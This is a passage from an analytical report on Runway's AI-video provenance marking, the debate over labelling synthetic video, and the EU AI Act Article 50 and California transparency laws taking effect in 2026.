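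Both methods also need a database that outsiders can query. A viewer with an unmarked clip would have to know which company's database to search, or a shared service would have to search them all. Young and colleagues list the choice between central and decentralised storage as a subject for further research.

### What Runway has documented

Neither Ghadiyaram's 2024 post nor Runway's safety page describes a recovery system of this kind.

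However, Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in their Runway image when they checked it with Gemini. They don't explain why Google's watermark was there. Runway may have licensed it, the image may have passed through a Google model, or Gemini's result may have been wrong. The finding makes it more plausible that Runway uses both metadata and watermarks, at least on some images, but one image from 2026 is weak evidence about its videos and no evidence of what Ghadiyaram meant by "invisible watermarks" in 2024.

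Runway has a reason to clarify this, because the EU's code of practice calls for at least two layers of marking on AI video, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. A researcher could start by checking Runway videos for SynthID before and after uploading them.

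## The dispute over labelling AI video and the rules now in force

The dispute over labelling AI video is mostly about the videos without a label. Supporters of Content Credentials hope to make such videos rare by getting more companies to adopt the standard. Critics reply that people who want to deceive viewers can still remove the marks. The EU and California nevertheless made marking compulsory from August 2026, so Runway's voluntary promise now overlaps with legal duties.

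### The case for a shared standard

A common format lets a platform use the same software to read files from Runway, OpenAI and any other company that follows the standard. If every AI company marked its files in its own way, each platform would need a separate detector for each company.

C2PA's best evidence that this works at scale comes from TikTok. When TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, C2PA announced that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. However, the total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators add themselves, with no breakdown, so credentials might account for most of it or very little. C2PA also does not estimate how much AI content TikTok missed, and TikTok failed to label Runway's image in the September upload test.

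### What a missing label tells a viewer

Anyone can remove signed metadata before posting a file. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that a platform could deter this only by treating missing metadata as suspicious, so real content would need metadata too. They doubt the online world is orderly enough for that. Some AI companies will opt out, and people who run models on their own computers can skip marking.

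A missing label is stronger evidence that a video is real when a larger share of AI videos are labelled. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 40% of them and never labels a real video by mistake. That leaves 880 unlabelled videos, of which 180 are AI-generated. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-generated is therefore about 20%, only somewhat lower than the 30% for the whole feed. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI videos, the chance would fall to about 4%.

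The critics' objection is strong when few AI videos are labelled and weakens as coverage improves. It remains strong for deliberate deception, because someone passing off a Runway clip as news footage has a strong reason to remove the label. Labels could therefore remain rare on the most harmful videos even if overall coverage were very high.

Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to measure how much synthetic content is circulating, much as health officials test wastewater for disease. Lost watermarks matter less for this purpose because the estimate can be adjusted for them. If a detector is known to find 60% of a company's videos and it finds 1,200 in a sample, the true number is about 2,000. Their paper focuses on text, but they note that video is easier to watermark. This seems a sensible use of watermarks, although it misses videos from generators that don't add them and can't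 help a viewer decide whether to believe a given video.

Labels might also make unlabelled videos more believable. Becker, the California state senator behind a 2026 bill on AI labelling, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. Becker's statement, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), cites no experiment, but researchers could test the claim by showing people the same unlabelled video with and without labels on the videos around it.

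The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, replied that visible labels are still the most accessible way for people to learn quickly where content came from. This is a good point, because viewers usually won't open a separate tool to check. TechNet, a technology industry group, called compulsory visible labelling unfeasible.

Microsoft's report describes an attack that makes real pictures look fake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes a variant in which an AI system adds a new watermark to a genuine video and returns it otherwise unchanged. A signed editing history would help only if the camera signed the original.

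### Signing real footage instead

Some people in broadcasting think that signing authentic footage should be the priority. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), a column on AI disinformation in Ukraine, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (Kodera) writes that people once expected signatures to help them spot fakes, but that the problem now is how to sign real footage, because AI video can look flawless.

The best argument for signing real footage is that a broadcaster wants its signature to survive and will pay to preserve it, whereas someone using AI to deceive wants to remove the mark. Signing real footage also doesn't require every AI company to cooperate.

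Keeping a C2PA credential attached to video from the camera to the viewer is difficult. Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but that specialised news-editing programs do not. A broadcaster would also have to check its video servers, encoders and content management system, any of which might discard the credential. Kodera recommends that broadcasters measure how many credentials survive their workflow and require C2PA support when they buy equipment.

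Even a perfect signing system inside broadcasters would not cover the video that witnesses film on their phones, which includes much important footage. If viewers learn to trust only signed video, they may dismiss a real recording from an older device. California will require manufacturers to build signing into cameras and phones, but only those first produced for sale in the state from 2028.

Signing real footage and marking AI output are compatible, and California has chosen to do both. The Assembly committee summarises the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying the labels prominently. Unmarked content would deserve more suspicion if most real and AI content were marked, but that is a long way off.

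### The privacy objection

Privacy matters more as more real footage carries credentials. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, based on research that ended in mid-2025, warns that credentials can include the exact place of recording and details about the creator, and that the absence of C2PA data can reduce trust in a file. Signing a video of the police might therefore expose the protester who filmed it, but leaving it unsigned might mean that nobody believes it.

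C2PA answers that creators should be able to opt in and can redact sensitive data. The World Privacy Forum replies that some data can't be redacted and that products might not follow the guidance. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. These concerns are serious for cameras, and opt-in is weak protection if audiences start to expect a signature.

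The objection is much weaker for a video that Runway's model made from a prompt, since the minimum manifest doesn't identify the customer. The main remaining risk comes from the unique identifier that California requires in each hidden disclosure. If Runway records which account produced each identifier, it could trace a video to a customer, or a court could order it to, although an ordinary viewer could not.

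Disability Rights California raised a separate problem with compulsory marks on AI voices. People with conditions such as ALS use these voices to speak, and a mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. California's legislature responded by exempting systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) applies to providers, including companies that put generative AI systems on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The rule therefore covers Runway if it offers its tools in the EU.

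The law requires providers to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the current state of the technology.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply with the labelling rules immediately, while those already on the market had until 2 December. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, a guide from the law firm Goodwin, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

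The faulty credential that Mei and colleagues found on a Gen-4.5 clip in November was therefore not necessarily a breach. If Runway had put the system on the EU market before August, the marking duty did not yet apply to it. The same fault would be harder to excuse now that the later deadline has passed, but it passed so recently that regulators have had almost no time to enforce it.

Visible disclosure comes under Article 50(4), not Article 50(2), and the duty falls on deployers, meaning organisations and people who use AI professionally. A business that publishes a realistic Runway video of a real politician must disclose that it is AI-generated. Article 50(4) does not apply to someone who posts the same video as a hobby, because they are not a deployer. Artistic and satirical work has separate provisions.

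### Why metadata alone falls short of the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives providers a detailed way to meet Article 50(2). For video, signatories must use at least two layers: digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The code requires more than one layer on the grounds that no single technique is currently effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

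IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports this conclusion in *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If IPTC is right, Runway's use of C2PA covers the code's first layer, provided the signature works.

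The code allows a provider to use only one technique if it can prove that the results are at least as good. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the provider can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. A company relying only on C2PA would struggle to prove that its results are as good, because ordinary re-encoding removes the manifest.

It is still unclear whether Runway's videos have the second layer, since the only evidence is one sentence from Ghadiyaram and the SynthID result for a single image.

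Signatories have several other duties that would affect Runway:

- **Checking.** They must give the public a free way to detect their marks.
- **Existing marks.** They must keep recognisable metadata on files that customers upload for editing, as far as is technically feasible. This would matter for news footage edited in Aleph.
- **Customers.** Their terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. Runway's March usage policy has no such rule.
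- **Finding the right detector.** By 2 February 2027, they must adopt a shared way of directing a query to the correct detector, or put a public signpost in the content that identifies it.

Under the code, a signatory may rely on marks added by the company that supplied its model, but remains responsible for its own system's output. For example, a company offering Seedance through its own service would still be responsible for an unmarked video, even if it relied on ByteDance to add the marks.

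### Runway is not among the signatories

On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Runway is not among them or among the 219 signatories to the section for deployers.

Runway's absence from the code's signatories is weak evidence of its attitude to marking. Adobe, which founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, has not signed either, nor have ByteDance and TikTok. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* confirms that not signing does not breach the AI Act. Companies can still sign at any time.

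Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for this purpose, although it includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, and different national authorities will assess them individually. They may also receive more requests for information and have to compare their measures with those in the code.

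The code is likely to influence how regulators treat Runway even if the company has not signed it. If Runway uses only signed metadata on its videos, regulators comparing its measures with the code will probably first ask why there is no watermark.

### California's AI Transparency Act

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rule. It applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the three main duties as including a hidden disclosure in the content, offering the option of a visible one, and providing a free detection tool.

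Eight weeks later, Becker's SB 1000 changed most of this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. The table draws on the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026) and the comparison in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026):

| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than one million monthly visitors or users | Any number of users |
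| Hidden disclosure | In content the AI system created | In content the system created or altered, apart from minor changes |
| Visible disclosure | Companies had to offer it as an option | No requirement |
| Free checking tool | The company's own | The company's own or a suitable third party's |

Whether Runway had more than a million monthly users in August and September is unconfirmed, but this now matters little. The act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, and Runway lets people open free accounts on its website. TechNet asked for an exemption for services sold to businesses, but the final text doesn't include one.

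The hidden disclosure must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. A C2PA manifest can hold all of this. The exemption for "minor changes" covers edits such as cropping, resizing and colour adjustments, so replacing a background in Aleph would require a disclosure.

A company that relies on C2PA metadata will find the durability requirement harder to meet. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible, and a free video program can remove a manifest in seconds. The act does not name a technique, but it allows the disclosure to link to a permanent web page with the details. A watermark containing an identifier could provide that link and would be much harder to remove. California's wording therefore seems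 to favour a second layer of marking too, though no court has to read it that way.

The checking tool must accept an uploaded file or a link, display any provenance data about the system that it finds, and work without requiring users to visit the company's website. It must not reveal personal information unless the person has expressly agreed. If a company relies on someone else's tool, that tool must read the company's disclosures, and the company must make it easy to find in its own interface. Whether Runway offers or links to such a tool remains to be checked.

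The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for these penalties, and a viewer deceived by an unmarked video can't sue under the act.

The act is less clear about other companies' models on Runway's website. It applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" the system, which for Seedance might mean ByteDance, Runway or both. A company that licenses its system to another must notify the licensee of its obligations, but doesn't have to monitor what the licensee does.

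### Platform duties from January 2027

California's rules for large platforms take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Newsom signed AB 2713, which revises these rules, on the same day as SB 1000.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires platforms to detect provenance data and clearly show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated or recorded by a camera. Platforms must also name the AI system or device, where applicable, and let users inspect the underlying data. California has therefore moved the visible notice from the generator to the platform. This makes the notice more consistent but doesn't address Becker's worry that people will assume unlabelled videos are real.

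Where technically feasible, platforms also must not knowingly strip provenance data or signatures from content. AB 2713 extends this ban to downloads. This addresses a gap, since most of the original signals were gone when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts. It is unclear whether a platform that routinely re-encodes every upload strips data "knowingly". Such a platform could avoid the question by signing a new manifest for the re-encoded version.

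The California governor's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". If this refers to AB 2713, the description is too broad, because the bill restricts large platforms, not people who edit a video before uploading it.

These duties could help Runway's viewers more than anything Runway does itself, since so many credentials are lost or ignored on platforms. But platforms may ignore data that doesn't comply with widely adopted specifications. A platform could argue that a manifest with an invalid certificate, like the one on the Gen-4.5 clip, doesn't comply, so Runway needs to sign its videos with valid certificates for viewers to benefit.
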